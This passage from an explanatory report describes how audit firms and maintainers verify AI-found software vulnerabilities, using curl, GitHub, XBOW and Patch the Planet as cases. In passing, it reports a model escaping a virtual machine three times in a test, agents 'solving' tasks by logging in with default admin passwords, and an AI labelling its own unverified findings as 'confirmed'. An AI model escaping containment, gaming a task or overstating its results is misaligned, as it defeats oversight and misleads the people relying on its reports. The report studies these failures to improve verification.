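- The number of findings reviewed and the number judged real, with duplicates, "won't fix" findings and harmless bugs counted separately.
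- How the developer chose findings for review, and the result for a random sample of the rest.
- Who reviewed them, who engaged the reviewers, whether they reproduced each flaw by running it, and how often two reviewers agreed.
- How many findings went to maintainers without review, and how many of those the maintainers accepted.
- The severity ratings of the model, the reviewers and the maintainers for the same findings, with the reasons for each rating.
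- How many findings the developer withdrew, and why.
- The share of reports patched after a fixed period, such as 90 or 180 days, leaving out flaws patched before the report.
- An estimate of how many vulnerabilities the tool missed, or a clear statement that the developer has none.

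## Verifying a finding before anyone relies on it

A published accuracy figure applies to a tool's findings as a group. If 94% of them are real, a firm with 100 findings has about six false ones and doesn't know which. So someone has to check each finding before a client delays a release or a maintainer rewrites code because of it.

The procedure has nine steps and ends with the reviewer accepting, rejecting or escalating the finding. Accepting it means the firm will stand behind it as a vulnerability. Rejecting it means the firm won't, and has recorded why. An ordinary bug counts as rejected, though the maintainer should still hear about it. If the reviewer can't decide, they escalate the case to a named person who can, usually a senior auditor or the maintainer.

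### 1. Restate the claim so that it can be tested

The reviewer writes down, in their own words, where the mistake is, what triggers it, who the attacker is and what the attacker gains. For the flaw in Outline, the claim would be that a user who has permission to edit a document but not manage it can become its administrator by adding a group they belong to. Anyone with a test copy could disprove that claim if it were false, but "insufficient authorization in group handling" is too vague to disprove.

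The security firm Trail of Bits publishes its checking procedure, *False Positive Check*, as instructions for an AI coding agent. The firm says that half of false positives are exposed when someone states the claim precisely, because it then makes no sense. It gives no data for this, so the figure is best read as an impression from practice.

Stating a claim precisely also exposes smaller errors. Domanski's *fp-check*, a fuller version of the same procedure, includes a worked example in which a program copies too much data into a block of 4,096 bytes. The example calls this a heap overflow, meaning it overwrites memory the program requested while running. But the code declares the block inside a function, so it is on the stack, which holds functions' local variables. The overflow is real, but different protections apply to the stack, so the severity could be wrong.

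If the reviewer can't name a result that would disprove the claim, they should ask the tool or its operator for a specific claim, and reject the finding if neither provides one.

### 2. Confirm that the code and version exist

Language models sometimes report flaws in code that doesn't exist. Dong and colleagues list these nonexistent candidates among the problems their design had to address. The reviewer opens the file at the version the tool examined, finds the function and line, and checks that the code is part of a released product.

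The published record of a flaw in curl, *CVE-2026-12064* (2026), shows how much detail a finding should include. It gives the first and last affected releases (7.81.0 and 8.20.0) and the change that introduced the flaw. It also states that the flaw affects only the command-line tool, not libcurl, the library that other programs build on. A client whose product contains only libcurl could therefore reject the finding for that product.

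A finding may be wrong if its line numbers don't match the code, or if the function it cites appears only in test code. But the reviewer may have the wrong version of the code, which is worth checking before rejecting the finding.

### 3. Show that an attacker can reach the flaw

The reviewer traces the attacker's input to the faulty operation and notes every check along the way. *fp-check* warns against analysing the suspicious lines in isolation. In its example of a false positive, a database query looks open to SQL injection, but the function passes the user's input as a separate value that the database never runs as code.

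Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake of assuming protections they haven't found in the source, so the same procedure has the checker ask whether it is doing this. A trace fails if the reviewer has filled a gap in it with an assumption, whether for or against the finding. It also fails if the attacker would need so much access beforehand that they would gain nothing more from the flaw.

Some traces are too complicated for a quick check. Trail of Bits moves a case to a longer procedure if the data passes through three or more modules, if the flaw depends on timing, or if the flaw concerns business logic without a clear specification. An audit firm could use the same conditions to decide when a junior reviewer should pass a case to a senior one.

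### 4. Reproduce the flaw in a clean environment

The reviewer installs the released version on a fresh machine, configures it as the documentation recommends, and follows the written steps. A tool that has worked on a system for hours may have created accounts or changed settings that the attack depends on.

A fresh installation can already be open to attack. When XBOW tested web applications from Docker Hub, a public collection of packaged software, it had to change the default passwords first because, according to Dolan-Gavitt, many agents otherwise "solved" the task by logging in as the administrator. XBOW also closed unnecessary network ports, because the agents were good at exploiting exposed services.

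The reviewer should then repeat the steps with harmless input in place of the attack. If the result is the same, the attack didn't cause it. The proof should also come from a channel that the tested system cannot write to, as Fujiyama and Shamim argue in *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing* (2026).

Replaying a fixed script is safer than letting an agent improvise. Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* mentions a test in which the firm asked GPT-5.6-Cyber to escape from a virtual machine, a simulated computer that isolates software from the real one. The model escaped three times. A machine used to reproduce a finding should therefore hold no client data or passwords.

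A failed reproduction doesn't disprove a finding, since some real flaws are hard to trigger. The reviewer should escalate a serious finding if the code still appears to support it, but can reject any finding if the attempt revealed a protection that the trace had missed.

### 5. Repeat the test on a patched build

As a control, the reviewer fixes only the bug described in the finding, rebuilds the program and repeats the same steps. *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test* (2026) defines a bug reproduction test as one that fails because of the bug and passes once the bug is fixed.

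If the attack still works, the finding has the wrong cause, and the reviewer should return to the first step with a corrected claim. A patch that stops Outline from adding groups at all would also block the attack, but it wouldn't confirm the cause. The reviewer therefore has to check that someone allowed to manage the document can still add a group.

### 6. Check for duplicates

The reviewer compares the finding with the project's open reports, its published vulnerabilities and the rest of the batch. Trail of Bits considers this the easiest step to automate, and says in *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) that even simple AI tools do well at comparing new reports with open ones, especially if they use the affected lines of code. With a large batch, it makes sense to do this before anyone tries to reproduce the findings.

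The reviewer should check for duplicates by comparing the causes of the reported problems. One faulty permission function can produce ten reports about ten different pages, while two reports about the same line can describe different mistakes. If a single patch fixes several findings that were counted separately, the check missed duplicates. The reviewer should merge a duplicate into the existing case and keep any new evidence. If the project marked the earlier report as fixed, the new one may show that the fix failed.

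### 7. Check the finding against the project's security boundary

Now that the reviewer knows what the program does, they still have to find out whether the project promised to prevent that behavior. The answer may be in a security policy, a threat model or the documentation for programmers who use the software.

Trail of Bits reports that its generic checking instructions help only up to a point, and that the best improvements require project-specific documents. It says the security documentation of pyca/cryptography, a Python library, was "dramatically effective" at reducing false positives, but gives no numbers. It recommends that maintainers add a file listing the documents AI tools should consult.

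Inferring the boundary from the code alone is circular, because the code is what's in doubt. If the documents don't settle where the boundary is, the reviewer should ask the maintainer a specific question, such as whether an editor is supposed to be able to add groups.

### 8. Rate severity independently

The reviewer rates the finding's severity before looking at the tool's rating. According to Trail of Bits, models without explicit guidance rate everything as critical, and a reviewer who starts from "critical" may choose a rating too close to it.

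It helps to rate the possible harm and the difficulty of the attack separately, as Trail of Bits does in its audit reports. The firm's *Anatomy of a Report* argues that a medium-severity flaw that is easy to exploit often matters more than a critical one that is well protected. A rating is unreliable if the reviewer can't say what access the attacker needs. If two reviewers' ratings differ by more than one level, someone more senior should decide.

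Experienced people can still disagree about whether a flaw matters. In *a CVE dispute* (2026), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, describes a flaw in how curl checks the certificates servers use to prove their identity. An attack would work only if an application deliberately used an odd host name beginning with a dot, the real host had a certificate covering that name, and the attacker ran an impostor of that host. The project considered this too unlikely to merit even its lowest severity rating and refused to issue a CVE record. MITRE, which runs the CVE catalogue, kept asking why. The project could answer each time with almost the same text and a link to the original public discussion, which is a good reason to record why each finding is rejected.

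### 9. Test the fix

Once a patch exists, the reviewer repeats the original attack, tries variations of it, runs the program's ordinary tests and looks for the same mistake in nearby code. The variations can expose fake fixes, which block only the attack the programmer could see.

Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which each agent received the code, an input that crashed the program and the crash log, then had to write a patch. A reviewer who reproduced a memory error in the earlier steps already has all three and can give them to an agent. But the agent's patch may also change behavior unrelated to the flaw, so Trail of Bits has built separate tools for finding such side effects.

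A finding stays open until its fix passes these tests. An appendix in Trail of Bits' published sample report lists each finding as fixed in a particular version or as open with the risk accepted, so the client can see which flaws someone chose to leave unfixed.

### What counts as proof

The right evidence depends on the kind of flaw.

| Kind of flaw | Evidence that supports it | What running the code leaves undecided |
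|---|---|---|
| Memory error | An instrumented build stops at the faulty access, and the patched build doesn't | Whether an attacker can supply that input in practice |
| Read across accounts | A random string from one account's private data appears in another account's session | Whether the project meant to share that data |
| Change across accounts | The victim's stored data is different after the attack | Whether the other user had permission to change it |
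| Redirect to another site | A browser that starts at the target's address ends at a domain the tester owns | Whether the site allows such redirects |
| Broken business rule | A written rule, with records from before and after that show an ordinary user breaking it | Whether the rule exists, if nobody wrote it down |
| Weak encryption | A calculation of how much work breaking it would take | Whether the program relies on it to protect anything |

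An instrumented build contains extra checks that stop the program at the first illegal memory access and report its location. Without them, the program may crash much later, in correct code, or may not crash at all. The checks also identify the kind of memory involved, so they would have revealed the heap and stack mistake in Domanski's example.

To prove that a flaw lets one account read another's private data, the reviewer needs at least two accounts and a list of what each may see. If the account meant to be an outsider accidentally belongs to a team that shares the data, the test will appear to succeed even though the access was allowed. Dolan-Gavitt describes planting strings by hand in Redmine, a project management program, where an agent then found a way past the access rules. Planted strings work for flaws that reveal information, but if a flaw lets someone change or delete data,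 the reviewer has to inspect the stored records instead.

Some results vary between attempts, so the reviewer has to separate the attack's effect from ordinary variation. XBOW does this when it checks for a kind of cache poisoning, in which an attacker makes a website's stored copy of a page show other visitors an error. Its code first sends ten ordinary requests and discards any responses that vary. After the attack, it checks that an ordinary request still gets the error page.

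Findings that depend on a business rule are the hardest to verify. Suppose an online shop lets a customer use the same discount code twice. A test can show that the second discount went through, but not whether the shop meant to prevent it. To confirm the finding, the reviewer needs a sentence in the shop's terms, a specification or an answer from the owner. Without one of these, the reviewer should escalate the case.

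### How five findings in curl became one

In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg describes how someone with access to Claude Mythos Preview used it to scan about 178,000 lines of curl's source code and sent the project a report listing five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". According to the report, the AI had confirmed each candidate by inspecting the source code a second time. The word "confirmed" amused Stenberg because the AI had applied it to its own findings.

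The curl security team examined the five for several hours.

| Findings | The team's decision | Step that decided it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | False positives, because the documentation for programmers already described the shortcomings | 7, the security boundary |
| 1 | "Just a bug" | Probably 7 or 8; Stenberg gives no reason |
| 1 | Vulnerability of low severity | Accepted, with the rating set at step 8 |

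The three false positives probably described curl's behavior correctly. But if a library's documentation says not to use a function in a certain way, the bug is in the program that does so, not in the library. To catch this, Mythos would have needed to compare its findings with the documentation; rereading the source code wouldn't have been enough. Giving the model the documentation might have eliminated all three before anyone at curl saw them.

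Mythos did much better at recognising ordinary bugs. Its report contained about twenty, and Stenberg saw barely any false positives among them. This suggests its main difficulty was deciding which flaws mattered for security.

A larger batch supports this reading. In November 2026, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, each with a test to reproduce it. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that the team accepted five as vulnerabilities. It classed another 36 as ordinary bugs, three as not bugs, and one as completely wrong. So 91% of the reports identified a real problem, but only 11% a vulnerability. A firm that accepted every finding with a working reproduction would probably have told its client that dozens of ordinary bugs were vulnerabilities.

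The 11% also partly reflects a stricter standard, because during 2026 curl began rejecting unlikely flaws that it might once have rated low. Taking this change into account, Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but far too often labelled bugs as vulnerabilities.

The completely wrong finding shows why it is worth testing a patched build. The model had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. A reviewer who applied the patch and repeated the test would have seen the program become less safe. Some other suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work out the fix.

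None of this checking could show what Mythos had missed. The curl release due to fix Mythos's one confirmed vulnerability came with 18 published vulnerabilities, a record for the project, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* (26 June 2026). One flaw fixed in that release, CVE-2026-12064, was in the command-line tool, which the Mythos report listed among the parts it had covered. The curl project learned of this flaw only on 12 June, more than five weeks after receiving the report.

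### Three working pipelines

GitHub, XBOW and the partnership between OpenAI and Trail of Bits all check AI findings before maintainers see them, but they divide the work differently. The partnership, called Patch the Planet, began in June 2026 and both finds and repairs flaws in open-source software.

| | GitHub Security Lab | XBOW | Patch the Planet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming the flaw | A researcher validates every report | Ordinary code checks evidence from the agent | An engineer reproduces the evidence |
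| Intended behavior | The researcher decides, helped by a threat model | The automatic check can miss it | The engineer checks the project's documents |
| Severity | The researcher generally drops minor flaws | Not described | The engineer reassesses it |
| The fix | Researchers help write and test it | Not described | Engineers write and test patches |
| Published results | 95% of reports fixed | 174 vulnerabilities reported, about 650 issues waiting (2025) | 2,055 issues reported, 472 patches merged |

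GitHub's method relies most on people. Stöckli told Help Net Security that every report includes a clear proof of concept, and that researchers usually send reports from their own accounts so that maintainers know whom to ask. He believes this cooperation contributes to the 95% fix rate. The rate covers only the findings that researchers chose to send, so it doesn't measure the tool's precision.

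XBOW's method can handle far more attempts. Its agents attacked each packaged application 100 times for each kind of flaw, and no person could have checked every claimed success. But the company still had hundreds of issues waiting, because finding the maintainers and sending them reports was the hardest part to automate. The method is also weakest on permission checks, which GitHub's researchers looked at first.

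OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes one pipeline that combines the two approaches. It takes old vulnerabilities and searches other code for similar mistakes. AI judges filter out likely false positives and duplicates, then engineers confirm the rest by hand. OpenAI admits that its frontier models still produce a high volume of false positives, which is credible because the admission goes against the company's interests.

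By early November, Trail of Bits had written patches for 33% of the issues it had reported, and projects had merged 23%. These shares aren't comparable with GitHub's 95%, because many of the reports were recent and the total includes issues other than severe vulnerabilities. Trail of Bits doesn't publish how many reports maintainers rejected, so outsiders can't calculate an accuracy rate.

Trail of Bits publishes comments from maintainers. One maintainer wrote that other AI reports are usually right that a bug exists but almost always wrong about the project's security model. The firm presumably selected the comments, which are full of praise for its work, but this complaint matches Stenberg's experience with reports from a different company.

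A fully automatic pipeline would be cheaper, but it can still report false findings. Dong and colleagues built a system in which an AI agent checks each candidate against the code and generates a proof of concept before reporting it, and 7 of its 31 reports were false. An audit firm would do better to let ordinary code confirm what it can, such as redirects and planted strings, and have its people judge permissions, business rules and severity.

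### When a sample can replace full checking

Trail of Bits' instructions require every suspected bug to go through every phase, with no sampling, and list "efficiency" among the excuses to reject. This is the right rule when somebody will act on each finding individually. A sample can show that about 90% of the findings in a batch are real, but a maintainer who receives one of the false ones still wastes an afternoon on it.

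A sample is enough when the firm only needs to know about the batch as a whole, for instance to compare two tools or to watch for a drop in quality after a model update. If a tool reports 200 calls to the same faulty function, and the fix will be in that function, the reviewer can also use a sample, verifying the function fully and checking only some of the calls.

Sampling rejected findings takes more care. Suppose an AI filter discards 600 candidates, and auditors check 100 of them at random without finding a real flaw. At the usual 95% confidence, up to about 16 real flaws could remain among the 600. A client might accept that if all 600 claims were minor, but a person should check every claim that involves stolen funds or full control of a server. If the sample contains a real flaw, the auditors should go back through all the discarded findings of that type.

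Rejected findings are worth reviewing again as a group. Trail of Bits checks whether flaws rejected individually could be combined into an attack. For example, a flaw that reveals internal user numbers may be harmless until another flaw lets anyone who knows a user's number reset that user's password.

### What the audit report should disclose

Audit reports already carry warnings about coverage. Trail of Bits' *cURL Security Assessment* (2022) tells readers that the work had a time limit, that the findings are not a comprehensive list of flaws, and that an automated tool may not finish its analysis in the time available. With AI, a client needs to know more about who or what examined each part of the code. A useful statement might read:

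> Two auditors spent eight person-weeks on this review. An AI tool (model version and settings in Appendix A) searched the server code three times between 3 and 7 March. It produced 212 candidate findings, of which 58 were duplicates. The auditors checked the other 154, accepted 19, rejected 131 and could not resolve four, which Appendix B describes. They also read the login and permission code before seeing the tool's results. Neither the auditors nor the tool examined the mobile application.

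The last sentence may be the most important, because clients should know if nobody looked at part of the code. For the parts that only the tool searched, the firm should keep evidence that the tool ran there and didn't fail silently, as the AI Cyber Challenge winner did on POI.

The hours people spend on an audit matter too, but they are a weaker guide to its thoroughness than they used to be. Trail of Bits prints the person-weeks on the cover of each report and calls this the most important number for judging how much weight a finding should carry. But the firm also says that GPT-5.5-Cyber took under a day to build a fuzzing set-up that would have taken one of the firm's specialists two to three weeks. (OpenAI puts it at "at least several weeks".) Two audits that each took eight person-weeks could now involve very different amounts of searching, so a report should give the people's hours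 and the tool's coverage separately.

For each finding, the client should be able to see whether the auditors ran the attack or only read the code. A finding based only on reading can still be right, but the client may want to test it before making an expensive change.

### Who signs

A named auditor should sign the report, and the firm should take responsibility for it. A tool can't explain its findings to a client a year later, and its developer hasn't agreed to the scope of the audit.

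ISA 620, the international standard on using the work of an auditor's expert, covers a similar situation in financial auditing, such as when an auditor relies on a property valuer. The auditor must first assess whether the expert is competent, capable and objective, understand enough of the field to judge the work, and agree on its scope with the expert. Once the work is done, the auditor must evaluate whether the conclusions are reasonable and consistent with other evidence, and examine any important assumptions, methods and source data. The auditor remains solely responsible for the audit opinion.

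ISA 620 is a useful analogy for assessing AI tools, although it doesn't govern security audits and its experts are people or organisations. A firm can assess a tool's competence by measuring its precision and recall on similar code. The tool's objectivity is in doubt if the only accuracy figures come from the vendor, or if the same model both found and confirmed the flaw. The source data are the exact version of the code and the documents the tool received, and the tool's most important assumption is usually the threat model.

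The standard requires auditors to understand the field, which limits what they can delegate to a tool. An auditor who signs the report should have seen the evidence for every accepted finding and be able to defend the finding without the tool's explanation. If nobody at the firm can do that for a particular finding, the report should list it as unresolved.

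## Workload, over-reliance and loss of skill among human reviewers

AI tools can produce findings faster than experts can check them. Suppose each check takes 1.5 hours on average. If 15% of a tool's findings are real, reviewers check an average of between six and seven findings to confirm one, which takes 10 hours. If 90% are real, confirming one takes about 1.7 hours.

Now suppose that 200 new findings arrive every week, and two reviewers have 60 hours a week between them. They can check 40.

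| | 15% of findings real | 90% of findings real |
|---|---|---|
| Real findings among the 200 | 30 | 180 |
| Real findings confirmed that week | 6 | 36 |
| Real findings left waiting | 24 | 144 |

With higher precision, reviewers spend much less time per confirmed flaw, but they still get through only 40 findings, and more of the findings they don't reach are real. Repairing each confirmed flaw also takes time, which the table does not include.

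Rejecting a false finding often takes less time than confirming a real one, so a better formula counts them separately:

```
cost per real finding = time to confirm + time to reject × (1 − p) / p
```

If reviewers could reject a false finding in 10 minutes, the review time per real finding would fall from 10 hours to about 2.4 hours at 15% precision, meaning that 15% of reported findings are real. At 90% precision, the same change would save only about nine minutes per real finding.

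One respondent to a survey by Pentest-Tools, a company that sells testing software, spent two days on 300 AI findings and judged 250 of them junk, according to ITPro's *I bought the tool to save time*. That is only a few minutes per finding, so most of the junk was probably easy to recognise. Asked about an engagement that produced 500 or more candidate findings, a fifth of respondents said they had a workflow for it, 39% said it would strain their team, and 30% called it unmanageable. Pentest-Tools has a commercial interest in these answers, but maintainers of open-source software describe similar problems.

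### What happened to the people who receive reports

curl's maintainers have experienced both situations in the table. From 2019 the project paid outsiders for valid reports, and this led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. Then the share of reports that turned out to be vulnerabilities fell from above 15% to below 5% in 2025, as Stenberg explains in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). The project stopped paying at the end of January 2026, hoping to remove the incentive to invent flaws.

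By April, false reports had mostly stopped. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg put the confirmed share back at 15% to 16%, and many more of the rest described ordinary bugs. But reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate.

Ending the payments may have helped, but it probably wasn't the main cause. Stenberg credited better tools, according to the Swedish trade paper Elektroniktidningen, and the maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js agreed with him.

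Good reports create more work than bad ones because somebody has to fix the problem. In *The pressure*, Willison (2026) quoted Stenberg as saying in late May that more than one report a day was arriving, four to five times the 2024 rate, and that he was working more than ever. In April he had expected curl to publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, but by November he had counted 81.

On the Linux kernel's private security list, the main problem was duplicates. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, complained in May that different people kept finding the same flaws with the same tools (GamingOnLinux, *Linux head says AI tools are great*, 2026). People on the list spent their time forwarding reports or replying that somebody had already fixed the flaw. If half the 200 weekly findings in the example were repeats, the reviewers would waste half their checks.

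According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, most bugs reported to the security team are ordinary ones, sent there because the reporters don't know the kernel's threat model. Ordinary bugs still take up maintainers' time. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* (2026) reports that Jakub Kicinski, who maintains the kernel's networking code, estimated that a third to a half of 648 patches in one development cycle were low-priority changes driven by AI, and described his team as "completely overwhelmed".

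On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source reward programme. It said that automated submissions had risen significantly and that the vast majority were invalid (Help Net Security, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, 2026). Google has promised an update in early 2027.

This seems to contradict Stenberg's experience. Money may explain part of the difference, because curl no longer pays for reports, while Google offered between $100 and $31,337 per flaw, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (2026). The two may also count invalid reports differently. Even after curl's reports improved, about 85% of them were not vulnerabilities. A reward programme might call all of those invalid, although about half described real bugs.

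The flood of junk reports affects skilled researchers too. Shubham Shah, who co-founded the security company Assetnote, complains that organisations now take far longer to review legitimate reports. He can't see himself continuing to send original research to some programmes, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*. If others do the same, the programmes will lose the reports most worth reading.

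### Requiring proof

Requiring proof makes false findings less work to reject. In *Raising the bar*, GitHub asks for a working proof of concept that shows an attacker crossing a security boundary. It welcomes AI-assisted reports if the reporter has validated them. Reports in categories GitHub has already ruled out may lower the reporter's reputation score, and low-risk findings that lead to a fix now earn merchandise instead of cash.

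Requiring a proof filters out fewer bad reports than it used to, because AI can now write the proof. Stenberg says proofs once took reporters a lot of work and now take "a prompt or two". A working test also doesn't show that a bug is a vulnerability, as curl found with Anthropic's 45 reports. GitHub's rule should work better than only requiring a reproducer, because the reporter has to show harm as well as misbehaving code.

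Strict rules also exclude real flaws that are hard to demonstrate. The security firm SRLabs suggests a more flexible rule in *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck*. Under this rule, nobody works on a finding until it comes with a small reproducer, a failing test, or an argument showing how untrusted input reaches a sensitive operation. A reviewer can check the argument against the code, though this takes longer than running a script.

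In March, before it suspended its programme, Google began requiring stronger evidence, such as a reproduction in its automated testing service OSS-Fuzz, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). The requirement evidently didn't reduce the number of invalid reports enough.

### Limiting reporters

The Linux kernel's newest rules limit how much work one reporter can create. New reporters must send a single report and wait until someone confirms it is in good shape before sending more, according to *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026). If a reporter doesn't answer questions within seven days, the maintainers will probably drop the report. These rules should discourage people from forwarding a model's output without understanding it, but they don't limit the total workload when many people each send one good report.

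The kernel's rules also treat bugs found with AI as public from the start, because several researchers tend to find the same bug within a day. Reporters post the fix publicly but send the reproducer only to the maintainers. In October, curl likewise made low- and medium-severity reports public. Stenberg admits that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit those flaws, but hopes more people will help assess and fix them.

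Charging for each report would discourage careless ones, but Stenberg rejected the idea because international payments and refunds create extra work, and a fee would deter some people with real findings.

curl's most drastic step was to accept no vulnerability reports in July 2026. The maintainers rested and returned to work they had neglected, and Stenberg called it possibly the project's best decision in a long while. He didn't yet know whether attackers had gained anything from the break. That autumn, a report of a high-severity flaw led the project to bring a release forward by a few weeks, according to Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026). If that report had arrived in July, nobody would have acted on it until August.

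### AI triage

Maintainers can also use AI to sort reports. Tom's Hardware reports that the kernel's developers use several leading models to help review patches and filter out invented results. IBM executive Jamie Thomas wants AI tools to do this for open-source projects in general and to identify duplicate reports and urgent flaws, according to TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem*.

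Filtering helps most when few findings are real. Suppose a filter keeps 90% of real findings and 10% of false ones. At 15% precision, it would reduce the week's 200 findings to 44, including 27 of the 30 real ones. Checking those would take 66 hours, so the two reviewers could almost keep up. The filter would discard three real flaws, but without it the reviewers would have left 24 unchecked that week.

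At 90% precision, the same filter would remove only 36 findings, and half of them would be real vulnerabilities or bugs. A filter for false findings would therefore help curl little now. A tool that recognised duplicates and distinguished vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs would help more, but Stenberg says AI is still bad at the second task.

### Patches sent with reports

Torvalds wants people who find bugs with AI to write a patch too. A patch can be easier to handle than a report, because software can test it before a person reads it. At curl, about 200 automated jobs check each proposed change, and Stenberg said in January that low-quality patches had not been a problem there.

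Those checks can miss fake fixes. Researchers at the password manager company 1Password found that 49.3% of AI-written patches left at least one way to exploit the flaw, according to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* (2026). Another 20.1% fixed the flaw but changed the program's behavior, and only about a quarter were clean. The models did much better with proper background information, so a reporter who knows the project may submit better patches than these figures suggest.

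Patches also need review, as Kicinski's experience shows. For code that hardly anyone uses, deleting it may be better than patching it. Kernel developers have removed drivers for obsolete hardware, partly because AI tools kept finding flaws in them that somebody had to investigate. Deleting a driver removes its flaws and ends the reports, but anyone who still has the hardware loses support.

### When reviewers stop looking

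A reviewer who rejects four findings out of five has good reason to stay careful. About 80% of the AI findings at SRLabs in 2025 were false, and *Enhancing our Code Audits with AI* (SRLabs, 2025) counts this as an advantage because the auditors could never trust the tool blindly. If 95% of findings are real, a careful check changes the result only one time in 20, and checking starts to feel like a waste of time.

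Errors can be harder to notice simply because they are rare. For their 2005 paper *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for objects in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the objects when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

If reviewers of findings also missed a larger share of false ones when these were rarer, a more precise tool would still give a cleaner report. In a batch of 200 findings with 100 false ones, a 7% miss rate would let through seven false findings. With only two false findings in the batch, a 30% miss rate would let through fewer than one on average. Misplaced trust does more damage when a tool wrongly calls code safe than when it reports a problem that isn't there.

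People who distrust AI don't always check its work. SRLabs reports that Sonar, which sells code-checking software, found that 96% of developers don't fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always check it before committing it. In the Pentest-Tools survey, just over six in ten practitioners said that only 5% to 25% of their AI findings needed significant manual validation. Some may be accepting the rest without a proper check.

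A reviewer's judgement can also shift towards a tool's verdict, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In the 2023 paper *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for mammograms, supposedly from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy among very experienced radiologists fell less, but still dropped from 82% to 46%.

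Few experiments have tested how AI tools affect human reviewers of code, and fewer still have done so in security. The closest is a 2024 study, *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, in which Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues had 29 experts review programs with or without an AI-written review to start from. Those who started from the AI's review concentrated on the places it mentioned. They reported a larger number of minor problems but not of serious ones, and they saved no time.

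Earlier comments don't always narrow a reviewer's attention. In *Primers or Reminders?*, a 2020 experiment with 85 developers, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli showed some reviewers an existing comment about one bug. When the comment described a kind of bug that reviewers don't normally consider, they were more likely to find another like it and just as likely to find other kinds. This may not hold for a full AI review, which can look finished in a way that a single comment doesn't.

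In security, the best evidence of over-reliance is the reverse-engineering study by Basque and colleagues, in which three participants reported an overflow that their assistant had wrongly suggested. Three cases are too few to show how often this happens. Researchers could measure it by giving auditors the same findings with a correct verdict, a wrong verdict or no verdict, chosen at random.

### Whether auditors lose skill

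Even careful auditors may get worse at a task they no longer practise. The best-known evidence comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after.

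The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the drop probably wasn't due to chance. But the study was observational, and the doctors' workload or the mix of patients may have changed at the same time. The study also can't show whether the doctors had lost skill or simply paid less attention when the AI was off. The difference matters to an audit firm because attention might recover quickly, while lost skill would require retraining.

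In a randomised trial reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Anthropic, 2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 mostly junior programmers learn an unfamiliar Python library, half of them with an AI assistant. The assisted group averaged 50% on a test afterwards, while the others averaged 67%. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, which is closer to auditing than writing code is. The assistant did not save a significant amount of time.

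Participants who asked the assistant to explain things generally scored better than those who had it do the work. But participants chose how to use it, so those who scored better may have been keener to learn. The trial involved one short task with a test straight afterwards, so it can't show the effects of months of AI use. The result is more credible because it goes against the commercial interest of Anthropic, which sells an AI coding assistant.

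Least Authority's *Avoiding Knowledge Collapse in Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Security Audits* extends the concern from individuals to the whole profession. The audit firm draws on a theoretical model by the economists Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, in which difficult work produces both an answer and knowledge that other people can reuse. In an audit, the answer is the finding, and the reusable knowledge includes an understanding of why the mistake happened and where similar ones are likely. If AI supplies the answer with little human effort, people have less reason to do the work that produces the knowledge. Audits could then improve for a while even as the profession's expertise declines.

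The argument is plausible, but Least Authority offers no data, and it sells audits by human experts. Some evidence suggests that handling AI reports can crowd out other work. The curl maintainers spent so much time on vulnerability reports that they neglected parts of their code until the July break let them return to them. Least Authority borrows the writer Cory Doctorow's term "reverse centaur" for a person who serves as a machine's assistant. An auditor who spends every day accepting and rejecting a model's findings would fit that description.

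Junior auditors are most at risk. In 2025, SRLabs predicted that by 2026 a well-tuned model might fully replace a junior auditor on certain standard tasks. Juniors also gain the experience they need to become senior auditors by doing those tasks. A firm that stops hiring juniors saves money immediately but may not run short of senior auditors for years. It can also hope to hire auditors its competitors have trained, but that won't work if every firm stops hiring juniors.

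On the other hand, tools can teach. In the study by Basque and colleagues, novices understood programs much faster with an assistant. The study didn't test whether they could work better without it afterwards, which a firm training auditors would need to know. SRLabs has tried having models ask auditors probing questions about the code instead of giving answers. Most of the models it tried in 2025 kept offering solutions, which could mislead the auditors. Newer models may be better at keeping to questions.

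Sharing knowledge could also slow the collapse that Least Authority fears. Stenberg hopes that handling minor vulnerabilities in public will make the lessons from each case easier to find. An audit firm could do something similar by having auditors briefly explain in writing the cause of each confirmed flaw before they read the model's version, then discuss their explanations with junior staff. It could also have every auditor do part of each audit without AI, which would keep them in practice and reveal any decline in their skills.

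### Who should look first

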